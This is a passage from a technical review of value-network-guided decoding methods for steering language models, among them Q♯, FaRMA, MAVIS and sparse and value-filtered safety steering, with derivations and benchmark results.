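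Carleton and colleagues built MAVIS around this idea, with a separate value network for each reward, each based on TinyLlama, a small open model. They changed the training in two ways. First, they avoided TD(λ), which trains the network partly on its own predictions and can make it biased or unstable. The base model writes several continuations of a prompt, then several continuations of each of those, and so on, forming a tree. The target for a prefix is the average reward of all finished answers that branch from it. This average is less noisy than a single reward, but the model has to write many more answers per prompt.

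The other change in MAVIS is to train in rounds. The first value network learns from the base model's answers, the next from answers the base model writes when steered by the first, and so on for up to four rounds. This responds to Zhou and colleagues' objection that the plain value, which Han and colleagues had wrongly claimed to be optimal, underrates a text when the base model seldom writes its best endings.

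After the first round, however, adding the values is no longer exact. The helpfulness network now predicts how helpful an answer will be if a model steered towards helpfulness finishes it, while the harmlessness network predicts how harmless it will be if a model steered towards harmlessness finishes it. Their sum can therefore be high for a partial answer that has one very helpful ending and another very harmless one, even when no single ending is both.

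With Llama 2 models of 7 and 13 billion parameters as base models, MAVIS obtained a higher average reward than PPO in eight of ten single-reward comparisons, mostly at a similar or lower KL divergence. However, Carleton and colleagues kept adding rounds until MAVIS beat the competing methods on the test prompts, which made this result more likely.

Qwen 2.5 72B, a language model, also judged answers to 100 prompts, with helpfulness and harmlessness weighted equally. MAVIS won between 56% and 68% of comparisons with Rewarded Soup and with MOD, which combines the token probabilities of separately trained models. Against MOODPO, a single model trained to follow weights stated in its prompt, MAVIS won 62% of comparisons with the 13B model but only 35.5% with the 7B one. MOODPO responded much less to changes in the weights, which is a serious drawback in a system meant to be adjustable. MAVIS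 won 52% of comparisons with PARM, which uses one larger value network that takes the weights as an input. With so few prompts, that is effectively a tie. Adding a reward to PARM requires retraining that network, whereas MAVIS needs only one more small network.

For two rewards on the 13B model, MAVIS took about 19 GPU-hours to train and PPO just under 17. Although the value networks in MAVIS are small, generating the trees of answers takes time.

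### Value networks left over from PPO

Developers who have trained a model with PPO already have a value network if they kept the one from training. It predicts how the PPO-trained model will finish a text, so it is suitable for steering that model further but not the model from before PPO. Liu and colleagues used this kind of network to guide a Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations a few tokens ahead and chooses the next token based on how often the search visited it.

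A PPO-trained version of GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model, continued gloomy openings in a positive tone 52% of the time. The search raised this to 87% with no loss of fluency, as measured by perplexity. Searching with the reward model instead of the value network gave 81%. Using the value network to pick the best of 50 finished answers did not help (51%), while picking with the actual reward gave 72%. The value network may have failed here because PPO trains it to score unfinished text and never requires its score for a finished text to match the reward.

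The gains were much smaller on a LLaMA 7B chatbot, where the average reward rose only from 1.72 to 1.75. Liu and colleagues also estimate that the search makes generation 2S times slower, where S is the number of simulated continuations per token, though reusing parts of the search reduces this somewhat. The sentiment test used an S of 50, so generation would be up to 100 times slower.

### One call per candidate

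Value Augmented Sampling needs no search, but it still evaluates the value network once for every candidate token, which is its main computational bottleneck. With k = 20, a 200-token answer requires 4,000 evaluations of the value network, compared with 200 of the base model.

To share computation between some of these evaluations, Carleton and colleagues use a technique from Zhou and colleagues that appends all the candidates to a single copy of the text and blocks each candidate from influencing the others. The value network then scores them together. This sped up generation when the system produced many answers at once, but not when it produced one at a time.

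A more radical solution is a network that reads the text once and outputs a score for every token in the vocabulary, just as a language model outputs a probability for each. Han and colleagues tried several versions of this, but none matched their ordinary value network. Rare tokens hardly occur in the training data, so the network's scores for them were close to arbitrary. Averaging over the whole vocabulary to compute training targets, as CD-Q does, spread these errors to other predictions. Using only the sampled token worked much better. Scoring only the most likely tokens during generation also helped, as did an architecture that gives rare tokens a shared default score.

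Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, had more success with a network they call FaRMA. Its training alternates between two tasks. In one, the network trains on pairs of complete answers, like an ordinary reward model. In the other, it learns to give each prefix the same score as its best one-token extension. FaRMA can find that extension in a single evaluation, whereas an ordinary value network would need one evaluation for every token in the vocabulary.

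They compared FaRMA with Controlled Decoding on summaries of Reddit posts, using Llama 3.2 1B as the base model and ten candidates per token. The call counts are averages per summary, and the times are for 100 summaries.

| | Base model calls | Scoring network calls | Minutes | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | – | 2 | 0.98 |
| Controlled Decoding | 60 | 603 | 29 | 1.15 |
| FaRMA | 53 | 53 | 5 | 2.05 |
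| PPO | – | – | 2 | 2.05 |

FaRMA was almost six times as fast as Controlled Decoding and matched PPO's reward. On dialogue with a 2.8B model, it was over five times as fast as Controlled Decoding, with a reward of 1.80 against 1.24. PPO's reward was 1.92. With a 7B model on a third dataset, FaRMA scored slightly below PARGS, a method that calls its reward model once per candidate. The difference was within the margin of error, and PARGS took more than four times as long.

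The speed clearly comes from scoring all candidates at once. The higher reward is harder to attribute, because FaRMA also predicts the reward of the best possible ending, while Controlled Decoding predicts the average. Rashid and colleagues defend this choice with an example in which one opening leads to a reward of 6 or −6 with equal probability, and another always leads to 4. The average rewards are 0 and 4, so Controlled Decoding favours the second opening, although only the first can lead to the best answer. FaRMA would score them 6 and 4 and favour the first. That is the better choice only if steering later in the answer can reliably avoid the bad ending. If sampling still reaches the bad ending half the time, the first opening earns 0 on average, and the second would have been better.

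## Q♯: which value the network has to predict

In Rashid and colleagues' example, the safe opening, with its certain reward of 4, has the higher average reward, but the risky opening could earn the highest reward. Neither measure is right in general, because the better choice depends on how strongly steering will act on the rest of the text. Zhou and colleagues' system, Q♯ (read "Q-sharp"), keeps the exponential rule of Controlled Decoding but replaces the plain value with the soft value, which takes the steering strength into account.

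### From whole answers to single tokens

Mudgal and colleagues had derived the exponential rule from an objective for one token at a time. Zhou and colleagues start from the whole answer:

objective = λ × average reward − KL divergence of the whole answer

The divergence of a whole answer is the sum of the divergences at each token, averaged over the texts the steered model writes. The best distribution is the one Lambert derives, in which the probability of each complete answer is its base probability times exp(λ × reward), divided by the total Z.

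Sampling one token at a time does not require Z. To find how often the best distribution continues an unfinished text with a particular token, add up its probabilities for all the answers that begin that way. Each answer contributes its base probability times exp(λ × reward). The sum is therefore proportional to the base probability of the token times an average over the base model's endings:

best probability of a token ∝ π_ref(token) × average of exp(λ × reward) over the base model's endings

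This is the familiar reweighting rule if the value network predicts

soft value = (1/λ) × ln( average of exp(λ × reward) )

With the soft value, the total that the rule divides by at each position equals exp(λ × soft value) for the text before the new token. Over a whole answer, the intermediate terms cancel, as they do in FUDGE, leaving exp(λ × reward)/Z. With a perfect network, the rule would therefore sample from the best distribution exactly.

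With the plain value, the terms do not cancel. The average of several exponentials is larger than the exponential of the average exponent, so the total is too large at any position where the candidate tokens differ in value. Answers that pass through such positions lose probability, even if they end well.

The soft value approaches the plain value as λ goes to 0 and the best reachable reward as λ grows. In Rashid and colleagues' example, the safe opening has a soft value of 4 at every λ. The risky opening's soft value is 1.7 at λ = 0.1 and 5.3 at λ = 1, and it overtakes the safe opening's at about λ = 0.34. At λ = 1, it equals the good ending's reward of 6 minus 0.7, the divergence in nats needed to reach that ending every time instead of half the time. In general, the soft value is the maximum, over all ways of steering from that point, of the average reward minus 1/λ times the divergence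 required.

Zhou and colleagues credit the formula to earlier work. The formula relies on the fact that adding a token to a text has only one possible result. They contribute a way to learn the soft value and a proof that the method converges.

### Stronger steering, worse results

A small tree from the same paper shows how the plain value goes wrong. The model first goes left or right. Going left always gives a reward of 0.1. Going right leads to a second choice, where the base model gets a reward of 1 with probability 0.05 and 0 otherwise. Suppose the base model goes left and right equally often, so its average reward is 0.075.

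The plain values are 0.1 for left and 0.05 for right. Steering by plain value therefore favours left at the first choice, although it would find the reward of 1 at the second choice if it got there. The soft value of going right is 0.08 at λ = 1, 0.70 at λ = 10 and 0.97 at λ = 100. The table gives the results of steering by each value.

| | λ = 1 | λ = 10 | λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain value: chance of going left | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.99 |
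| Plain value: average reward | 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.11 |
| Plain value: KL divergence (nats) | 0.02 | 1.16 | 0.67 |
| Soft value: chance of going left | 0.50 | 0.002 | 0.00 |
| Soft value: average reward | 0.11 | 0.997 | 1.00 |
| Soft value: KL divergence (nats) | 0.02 | 3.65 | 3.69 |

With the plain value, moderate steering helps because the steered model still goes right fairly often and then nearly always picks the reward of 1. The average reward peaks at about 0.47, near λ = 6.6. Stronger steering lowers it, and at λ = 100 the model almost never goes right.

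Part of the soft value's advantage at λ = 10 comes from moving further from the base model, so a fairer comparison holds the divergence fixed. At a divergence of 1.16 nats, the soft value gives an average reward of 0.53 (at a λ of about 3.9), compared with 0.44 for the plain value.

Zhou and colleagues also argue that under strong steering the plain value leads to a larger divergence if the base model rarely goes left. Their calculation counts only the first choice. Always getting the reward of 1 adds another 3.0 nats of divergence at the second choice, so the claim holds for whole answers only if the base model goes right more than 20 times as often as left.

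### Pass-or-fail rewards

In mathematics, the reward is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The plain value and the soft value then depend only on p, the chance that the base model will reach a correct answer from the text so far. Steering by plain value multiplies a token's probability by exp(λp), while steering by soft value multiplies it by 1 − p + p × exp(λ).

Zhou and colleagues mostly set λ to 10. With that setting, if one token leads to a correct answer 10% of the time and another 1% of the time, the soft value multiplies the odds of sampling the first over the second by 9.96, and the plain value multiplies them by only 2.5. If the chances are 95% and 50%, the soft value multiplies the odds by 1.9 and the plain value by 90. So the plain value steers too weakly where success is unlikely and much too strongly where it is likely.

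The soft-value figures are almost exactly the ratios of the two chances, which is FUDGE's rule. Zhou and colleagues distinguish FUDGE from their method because Yang and Klein derived it from Bayes' theorem rather than from a trade-off with KL divergence. For pass-or-fail rewards, however, Q♯'s rule approaches FUDGE's as λ grows. The ratio also caps the effect of the soft value, whereas the effect of the plain value grows without limit as λ grows.

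### Learning the distribution of rewards

Because the soft value depends on λ, a network trained to predict it directly would suit only one steering strength. Zhou and colleagues instead train the network to predict how likely each possible reward is when the base model finishes the text. The program can compute the soft value for any λ from these probabilities.

Suppose the network predicts a reward of 0 with probability 0.5, a reward of 0.5 with probability 0.3 and a reward of 1 with probability 0.2. The plain value is 0.35. The soft value is 0.51 at λ = 2 and 0.84 at λ = 10, where it depends almost entirely on the best ending.

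For pass-or-fail rewards, the network needs to output only p, the probability of a pass. It trains with cross-entropy loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. For other rewards, it can output a histogram. Mudgal et al. and Han et al. used squared error, which amounts to assuming that rewards follow a bell curve around their average, with the same width for every input. That assumption fits rewards of 0 or 1 badly.

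The next question is which texts to train on. A network trained only on the base model's texts may be accurate for those and inaccurate for the texts that the steered model begins, which are the ones it has to score in use. Q♯ therefore collects data in rounds:

1. The base model answers the training questions, a program marks the answers, and the network learns from them.
2. The model steered by that network starts new answers and stops at a random position in each.
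3. The base model finishes these answers, and the program marks them.
4. Every prefix from the switching point onwards gets the final mark as its label. The new examples join the old ones, and a fresh network trains on all of them.

This follows DAgger, a 2011 imitation learning algorithm that also collects training data in situations the learner itself reaches. The base model has to write the endings because the soft value is an average over its endings. If the steered model wrote them, the marks would already include the effect of steering, and the exponential would count that effect a second time. The correct prediction for a given text also stays the same from round to round, so the network has a fixed target and need not learn from its own predictions.

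Zhou and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the steered model's average shortfall from the best achievable objective shrinks towards zero. The proof assumes that some setting of the network's weights predicts the reward distribution correctly. It also has the model choose a random token at the switching point, a step that the practical version omits. For pass-or-fail rewards, the bound on the shortfall grows with 1/p, where p is the base model's chance of success, so the guarantee is weak for problems that the base model hardly ever solves. The bound is also proportional to the number of possible next tokens, which makes it too loose to predict how much data a real language model would need.

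### Results on mathematics

The main tests used Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion parameters and a value network built from Llama 3.2 1B. Zhou and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each training question and discarded questions whose answers were all correct or all wrong. They tested on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and on 500 competition problems from the MATH dataset. The accuracy figures are for a single sampled answer per problem.

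| | Base model | Plain value | Q♯ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama 3 8B | 69.1% | 77.8% (KL 6.39) | 78.4% (KL 2.65) |
| GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B | 82.9% | 84.5% (KL 7.43) | 85.1% (KL 3.67) |
| MATH, Llama 3 8B | 25.4% | 24.9% (KL 15.27) | 27.1% (KL 7.14) |
| MATH, Llama 3.1 8B | 43.9% | 45.3% (KL 26.8) | 46.7% (KL 8.69) |

Q♯ is only slightly more accurate than the plain value. On MATH with Llama 3.1, the gain of 1.4 percentage points amounts to seven problems, and the paper gives no margins of error. The difference in KL divergence is much clearer. Q♯'s was at most half the plain value's in every comparison, as one would expect from a rule that doesn't adjust sampling too strongly when success is already likely.

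In a test of different strengths on GSM8K validation problems, Q♯ also reached higher accuracy than the plain value at the same divergence. As λ increased, the plain value's divergence rose steeply and its accuracy eventually fell below the base model's, much as in the tree. Q♯ was far less sensitive to the choice of λ.

The results are still far from the theoretical optimum. If the reported divergences are totals in nats, Llama 3.1 steered by Q♯ on MATH scores 10 × 0.467 − 8.69, or about −4.0, on the objective at λ = 10. The base model scores 4.39, because it has no divergence to subtract. Q♯ also scores below the base model in the other three comparisons. Steering with the exact soft value could never score below the base model, so most of the divergence presumably comes from errors in the network's predictions, which can build up over an answer.

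In one GSM8K problem, a woman eats two cookies a night for 30 days and bakes them by the dozen. The base model correctly worked out that she needs 60 cookies, then jumped to an answer of seven dozen. The steered model began almost identically but divided 60 by 12 and got five. But steering does not always improve the reasoning. In another example, the steered model made the same confused division as the base model, yet still reached the correct answer.

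On MATH, the 1B network also raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B from 60.6% to 63.1%, and a 3B network raised it to 64.1%. The gains for Llama 3 70B were smaller, from 45.6% to 46.4% with the 1B network and 46.7% with the 3B one. Steering did not improve majority voting over eight of that model's answers, where accuracy went from 55.6% to 55.5% with the 1B network and 55.3% with the 3B one. Zhou and colleagues suggest that steering made the model's answers more varied, which helped on hard problems but made correct answers to easy ones less consistent.

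Q♯ also used the value network to choose among eight finished answers. On GSM8K with Llama 3 8B, this gave 85.9% accuracy for answers from the base model and 86.0% for steered answers. On MATH with Llama 3.1 8B, it gave 54.0% for both, so steering added nothing there. A majority vote, which needs no value network, did about as well on the base model's GSM8K answers (85.8%) and better on its MATH answers (57.0%).

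### A shortcut that fine-tuning did not remove

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether steering can correct an error learned in pretraining. In the star-graph task, several paths of equal length lead out from a central node. The model is given all the connections, a start and a goal, and has to write the path between them. Models trained only on next-token prediction learn to pick the first node at random and follow that path to its end, so with five paths they are right a fifth of the time.

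GPT-2 models learned this shortcut from 200,000 graphs, and each further method then trained on another 200,000. REINFORCE, a reinforcement-learning method, and RPO, a variant of DPO, did no better than choosing at random. DPO made both the correct and the incorrect paths less likely and ended with zero accuracy. Steering raised accuracy to nearly 100%.

The plain value did as well as the soft value here. The task has one difficult choice, at the first node, and the model then reliably follows whichever path it chose. Since no branch mixes good and bad endings, both values are highest at the same node. The experiment is therefore evidence that steering works better than these fine-tuning methods, but it doesn't show which value the network should predict. Zhou and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning failed because shortcuts are hard for a model to unlearn.

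### Which parts of Q♯ help

Further tests changed the training procedure one step at a time. The figures are accuracies on validation problems taken from the training sets, so they can be compared only with one another.

| Version | GSM8K, Llama 3 8B | MATH, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One round, one prefix per answer | 80.5% | 64.5% |
| One round, squared error | 81.4% | 65.4% |
| One round, scores for the whole vocabulary at once | 81.4% | 66.4% |
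| One round, standard settings | 82.3% | 67.4% |
| Two rounds, standard settings | 83.5% | 68.5% |

Labelling every prefix after the switching point helped most, although prefixes of the same answer are not independent examples. Predicting the reward distribution beat training with squared error by 0.9 and 2.0 points. Scoring one candidate at a time was about a point better than scoring the whole vocabulary at once, which agrees with Han and colleagues' findings.

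The second round of data added only 1.2 and 1.1 points. No version changed only the soft value to the plain one, so the tests do not measure how much of Q♯'s advantage comes from its central idea.

### Letting the steered model write the endings

Two other groups saw the same weakness in training only on the base model's texts, but they retrained the network differently. In both methods, as in MAVIS, the steered model writes each new training text from beginning to end, so later networks predict a plain average for the steered model.

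*Evolutionary Guided Decoding* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls its method Iterative Value Refinement. This is a different group from the Liu and colleagues who reused PPO's value network. The base model writes four answers to each prompt, and the network trains on them with the CD-FUDGE target. The model steered by this network at λ = 2 then writes new answers for a second round of training. An earlier version, *Iterative Value Function Optimization for Guided Decoding* (2025), explains that the method uses several answers per prompt because a single answer gives a very noisy estimate of the prompt's value.

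The network's target does not quite match the rule they use. Their formula for the best steered model is the whole-answer optimum, which requires the soft value, including its deduction for divergence. Their network predicts average reward without that deduction. The network can still learn that a risky beginning is worth pursuing once steering has become good at avoiding its bad endings, but the exact guarantee behind Q♯ does not apply.

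The dialogue experiment used Llama 3 8B as the base model and a 1B-parameter value network. GPT-4 compared each method's answers with the base model's. The training compute is an estimate for one batch, in units of 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations.

| Method | Win rate against the base model | Training cost |
|---|---|---|
| CD-FUDGE target | 64.9% | 0.25 |
| Value Augmented Sampling | 68.5% | 0.25 |
| IPO | 66.6% | 4.00 |
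| DPO | 72.5% | 4.00 |
| Iterative Value Refinement | 77.5% | 2.00 |

Iterative Value Refinement had the highest win rate and took half as much compute to train as DPO. But it took eight times as much as the other steering methods because it uses four answers per prompt and two rounds, so the comparison does not show that it makes better use of a fixed amount of training compute.

Separate tests with a block-wise search measured each change's contribution. On dialogue, Value Augmented Sampling reached an average reward of about 2.7. Sampling several answers per prompt gave 2.8, and adding the second round gave 3.1. A third round raised the reward only to 3.15. On summaries of Reddit posts, the second round raised the reward only from 4.25 to 4.3.

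One result complicates Liu and colleagues' explanation that a value network steers best when it was trained on texts like those it steers. They trained one network on answers from a safety-trained Llama 3 and another on answers from a version without safety training, then used both to steer each model against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful answers. The model without safety training did best with the network trained on its own answers, as the explanation predicts. Its rate of safe answers rose from 65.3% to 86.2% with that network and to 81.0% with the other. But the safety-trained model did better with the other model's network, which raised its rate from 92.9% to 97.5%, than with its own, which raised it to 96.1%. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model without safety training wrote more varied answers, which gave its network more to learn from. The test had only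 200 prompts, so the small difference for the safety-trained model may be chance.

### Adding up networks from successive rounds

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Frozen LLMs by Reinforcement Learning*, keep the network from every round. Their method, Iterative Reweight-then-Optimize, treats each steered model as the starting point for the next:

new probability of a token ∝ π_ref(token) × exp(λ₁ × V₁ + λ₂ × V₂ + …)

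V₁ is the plain value under the base model, V₂ is the plain value under the model steered by V₁, and so on. Each round has its own strength. The method comes from trust region policy optimisation, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that makes a limited improvement, then measures the values again before making the next.

This repairs the mistake in the tree. With λ = 10 in the first round, the model goes left 62% of the time, but when it goes right, it now gets the reward of 1 99.9% of the time. The second network therefore predicts 0.999 for right, while the first predicted 0.05. Adding the two networks' predictions gives 0.2 for left and 1.05 for right, and with λ = 10 again, the model goes right more than 99.9% of the time.

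Each round limits divergence only from the previous round's model, so the total divergence from the base model can keep growing. To limit this growth, Zhang and colleagues reduced the strength from 1 to 0.5 and then 0.4 over three rounds on their instruction-following task. They also prove that the average reward approaches the best possible as rounds and data increase, if the base model already gives reasonable probability to everything the best model would write. Each round adds another network to run when generating text, but they found two or three rounds sufficient.

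In practice, the system applies the sum of values to blocks of text instead of single tokens. It keeps several unfinished answers, samples several continuations of each, and retains those with the highest sums. The reward model then chooses the best complete answer, so the results combine the effects of the value networks, the search and this final choice.

On the 805 instructions of AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4 compared the answers with its own, with a correction for length. 7B value networks raised the win rate from 30.7% to 43.8% for Llama 3 8B and from 43.1% to 49.8% for Llama 3 70B. On summaries, 1B networks guiding a 1B model beat DPO by 14 percentage points. When they guided a 6.9B model, the margin was only two points, and reaching it took three rounds.

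The first network alone performed poorly at larger search budgets, and the later networks corrected this. Zhang and colleagues attribute the poor performance to the limited data in the first round. Neither they nor Liu and colleagues compared their method with Q♯, so it is unclear whether predicting the soft value or retraining on the steered model's own endings works better with equal compute.

The best block length also depended on the amount of training data. With 1,000 or 2,000 training examples, blocks of 32 or 64 tokens worked best, probably because the network could not yet distinguish between short continuations. With 4,000 or 8,000 examples, blocks of 16 tokens worked better.

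## Reweighting only some of the tokens

In the mathematics tests, Q♯ moved further from the base model than its rewards justified, probably because errors at many tokens added up. Two methods from 2026 are designed to limit this drift by leaving most tokens to the base model. Sparse Inference-time Alignment reweights the base model only where its next-token prediction is uncertain. Value-filtered decoding intervenes only when the base model samples a token that will probably lead to an unsafe answer.

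### How divergence adds up

The divergences at single tokens add up over a text. Steering that adds 0.05 nats at each of 200 tokens therefore adds 10 nats in total, the limit Mudgal and colleagues set for their comparisons. Steering only 20% of those tokens by the same amount adds 2 nats, because a token drawn from the base model's distribution adds nothing.

Steering only some of the tokens reduces the total divergence from the base model by less if those tokens are the ones that diverge most. Suppose only two tokens can come next, one has a value 0.5 higher than the other, and λ is 2. If the base model gives each a probability of 50%, reweighting adds 0.11 nats of divergence. If it gives the better token only 1%, reweighting adds about 0.01 nats. In a text with 40 positions of the first kind and 160 of the second, steering every position gives a total divergence of 6.0 nats, and steering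 only the 40 uncertain positions gives 4.4 nats.

Leaving confident choices alone saves little divergence when the value network is accurate, but it protects against the network's worst mistakes. If the network overrates the 1% token enough to multiply its odds by exp(5), the token's probability jumps to 60% and that one position adds 2.1 nats of divergence. The same error at an evenly split position adds less than 0.7 nats.

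### Steering where the base model is uncertain

In *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, Hu and colleagues compute the entropy of the base model's next-token distribution before each token. If the entropy exceeds a threshold, the value network scores the ten most likely tokens and the usual rule reweights them, with λ set to 1. Otherwise the base model samples as normal. A threshold of about 1.0 worked best across models and tasks. In nats, that is the entropy of a choice among about 2.7 equally likely tokens.

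In the restaurant review that begins "The soup was", the distribution over the next token had an entropy of 0.90 nats, so this rule would not reweight it, although "superb" has a far higher value than "cold". Measuring how much the choice of token affects the value would require scoring the candidates, which is the computation the rule is meant to avoid.

Hu and colleagues also changed the value network's training target. The CD-FUDGE target pulls the prediction for every prefix towards the final reward, while theirs requires only that the predictions over an answer average to the reward. For a three-token answer with a reward of 0.6, predictions of 0.2, 0.4 and 1.2 fit just as well as 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6. The target therefore doesn't determine the value of any single prefix, and the derivation of the reweighting rule no longer applies to the network's predictions. They also took the training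 answers from existing collections written by many different models.

The new target nevertheless gave better steering than the CD-FUDGE target. With every token steered, the average reward of Qwen3-1.7B on general instructions rose from 1.8 to 3.1 with the CD-FUDGE target and to 5.5 with the new target. On harmful requests, it rose from −6.5 to 13.0 with the CD-FUDGE target and to 16.3 with the new target.

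To find out why, Hu and colleagues inserted the phrase "Banana elephant purple." into answers. The new network scored the phrase well below the surrounding text, whereas the CD-FUDGE network reacted strongly only at the start of an answer. This suggests that the new network is sensitive to local quality, which helps when comparing candidate tokens. It is a doubtful test of accuracy, though, because the finished answer will still contain the phrase, so a correct prediction should stay low for the rest of the text.

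### What sparse steering gained

Rewards depended on which tokens were steered, as well as how many. Steering random tokens did poorly. Steering only the first tokens of an answer worked fairly well for harmful requests, where the uncertain positions were mostly near the beginning, but not for general instructions. The entropy rule gave higher rewards than either method at nearly every fraction of tokens steered.

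Rewards usually peaked when 20% to 80% of tokens were steered, so "sparse" steering sometimes covers most tokens. The share of tokens steered was higher for harmful requests because the base model was more uncertain on them. The table gives scores out of 10, assigned by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 100 prompts per task. "Instruct" is the developer's own fine-tuned version of each model.

| | Base model | Every token steered | Sparse steering | Instruct |
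|---|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions, Qwen3-1.7B | 6.66 | 6.89 | 6.97 | 6.95 |
| General instructions, Qwen3-4B | 7.17 | 7.18 | 7.69 | 7.62 |
| General instructions, Llama 3.2 3B | 3.99 | 6.09 | 6.25 | 7.37 |
| Harmful requests, Qwen3-1.7B | 3.27 | 8.11 | 8.17 | 5.61 |
| Harmful requests, Qwen3-4B | 6.63 | 9.56 | 9.34 | 8.84 |
| Harmful requests, Llama 3.2 3B | 1.53 | 5.49 | 5.33 | 9.04 |

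Steering some of the tokens clearly outperforms steering all of them only for Qwen3-4B on general instructions. In the other cases the two perform about equally, so steering the remaining tokens added computation without improving the answers.

Hu and colleagues argue that sparse steering also stays closer to the base model, but their evidence is indirect because they did not measure KL divergence. When they steered every token, raising λ lowered both Qwen models' rewards on general instructions, whereas sparse steering tolerated higher values. As they steered more tokens, the uncertainty of the output distribution first fell and then rose. They attribute the rise to noise from the value network overriding the base model's confident choices.

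One of the paper's examples shows why answers shouldn't be judged by reward alone. Qwen3-1.7B was asked who was the first person in the US civil rights movement to refuse to give up her bus seat to a white passenger. It answered "Mississippi Jim Hightower" with every token steered and Rosa Parks with 30% steered, and the reward rose from −19.4 to 11.9. But Claudette Colvin had refused nine months before Parks. The question comes from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around such popular misconceptions.

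The savings in computation are more certain. Scoring ten candidates with a value network as large as the base model takes about ten evaluations, or two per token on average if only 20% of tokens are steered. At that share, sparse steering matched the reward of best-of-8 in most settings, and Hu and colleagues estimate that it saved about fourfold in computation. Their estimate leaves out the base model's own evaluation for each token. With that included, sparse steering takes three evaluations per token and best-of-8 takes eight, so the saving is slightly under threefold. Steering every token takes eleven. Best-of-8 was also limited to selecting with the value network instead of a reward model, which may have weakened it.

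Sparse steering can also improve the answers that best-of-n chooses from. On an Nvidia H200 GPU, the combination reached the same quality as best-of-n alone in a fifth to a nineteenth of the time, but used about twice the memory.

### Removing tokens instead of reweighting them

Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, check every token but change few of them. Their value network predicts the plain value, here the chance that the finished answer will be safe. Tokens whose value is below a threshold c get a probability of zero. The others keep their relative probabilities:

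new probability of a token ∝ π_ref(token) if its value is at least c, and 0 otherwise

In the soup example, filtering with a threshold of 0.4 removes "cold" and leaves "fine" at 75% and "superb" at 25%. The average value is 0.60 and the divergence is 0.92 nats. Reweighting at λ = 5 gives almost the same divergence but an average value of 0.72, so filtering raises the average less efficiently.

The filter has an advantage at positions where every token is acceptable. If two tokens lead to a safe answer 99% and 95% of the time, reweighting at λ = 10 still multiplies the odds between them by 1.5, while the filter leaves the odds unchanged. In general, the filter's divergence from the base model at one position is −ln Z, where Z is the total base probability of the tokens it keeps. The divergence is zero when it keeps every token.

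The program draws one token from the base model and checks its value. If the value is too low, the program draws up to 39 more tokens and keeps the first that passes, or the one with the highest value if none does. If the first draw passes at every step, the answer is exactly what the base model would have written.

### A limit on needless changes

A change is needless if the base model's answer would have been safe anyway. Einbinder and colleagues prove a limit on how often this happens. For a prompt that the base model answers safely with probability p, the share of safe answers that the filter disturbs is at most

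c/(1 − c) × (1 − p)/p

An example with 1,000 answers shows where this limit comes from. If p is 0.9, 100 of the answers are unsafe. If c is 0.3, an answer whose value falls below the threshold has less than a 30% chance of ending safely, so more than 70% of such answers must end unsafely. Only 100 answers are unsafe, so at most 143 can fall below the threshold, and at most 43 of those are safe, which is 4.8% of the 900 safe answers. The limit is useless for prompts that usually get unsafe answers, because it exceeds 100% when p is, for example, 0.1.

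This argument needs exact values, so for a trained network, Einbinder and colleagues set the threshold c by experiment. They take safe answers from 1,000 held-out examples, record the lowest value the network predicts at any point in each, and choose c so that only a target share of these lowest values falls below it. This works even with a poor network, but the threshold is then lower and gives less protection. The guarantee holds on average over new prompts of the same kind as the held-out ones.

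In tests, the share of safe answers that the reweighting disturbed was close to the target. The table shows results on Anthropic's preference data, where 84% of the base model's answers were safe.

| Target for needless changes | All answers left unchanged | Safe answers | Helpful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 83.2% | 83.0% | 50.0% |
| 25% | 63.6% | 89.5% | 47.5% |
| 45% | 44.2% | 93.5% | 45.0% |
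| 65% | 31.4% | 96.0% | 43.0% |
| 85% | 12.8% | 96.0% | 42.0% |

The strictest target did not improve safety, even though the filter changed about 17% of answers. Needless changes can account for at most about 4 of those 17 percentage points, so the filter must have changed most of the unsafe answers, which apparently remained unsafe. With a low threshold, the filter can accept a replacement token that will probably lead to another unsafe answer.

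The instructions for a released value network support the same conclusion. In *value-steer safety value head (Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3)*, HenDav advises against steering with the calibrated threshold because it barely changes the rate of unsafe answers. Real gains in safety require a looser target, such as 45%, which lets steering change nearly half of the safe answers. That is still fewer than with the reweighting methods in the comparison, which changed every answer.

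Einbinder and colleagues tested prompts that the base model had already answered safely, rather than a separate set of harmless prompts. On Anthropic's data, reweighting and two related methods made these answers less safe and less helpful, while the filter caused no significant loss. On prompts that the base model had answered unsafely, all the methods did about equally well. The drop in helpfulness in the table is partly intended, because the judge counted carrying out a harmful request as helpful and refusing it as unhelpful. Llama 3.1 8B both labelled the training answers and judged the results, so the filter may have learned some of that model's mistakes.

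### When the rule chooses badly

A language model cannot change a token after sampling it. If steering skips a position where the base model samples a bad token, later reweighting can only steer toward the best continuation from that token.

An entropy rule can even make the results worse than no steering. In Zhou and colleagues' tree, going left always earns 0.1, and going right earns 1 only after a second choice that the base model makes 5% of the time. The first decision has an entropy of 0.69 nats and the second 0.20, so a threshold of 0.5 would steer only the first. At λ = 10, the soft value sends the model right almost every time because it is calculated as if steering continued to the end of the text. Without steering at the second decision, the model earns an average of 0.05, less than the 0.075 the base model earns alone. The plain value does better here, with an average of 0.08.

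Hu and colleagues acknowledge that some low-entropy tokens have large effects later on. Steering every token, including these, did little better than steering only some on harmful requests and no better on most others, which is the best evidence that skipping them seldom mattered in these tests. An average over 100 prompts could still hide a few serious failures.

Value-filtered decoding applies its filter at every position, but it can replace tokens that it should leave alone. In one example, the base model was declining to explain how to make a petrol bomb when the filter replaced a harmless word in the refusal. The new sentence led to a description of the device. Einbinder and colleagues give two more examples of the filter making a safe answer unsafe, but they don't report how often this happens.

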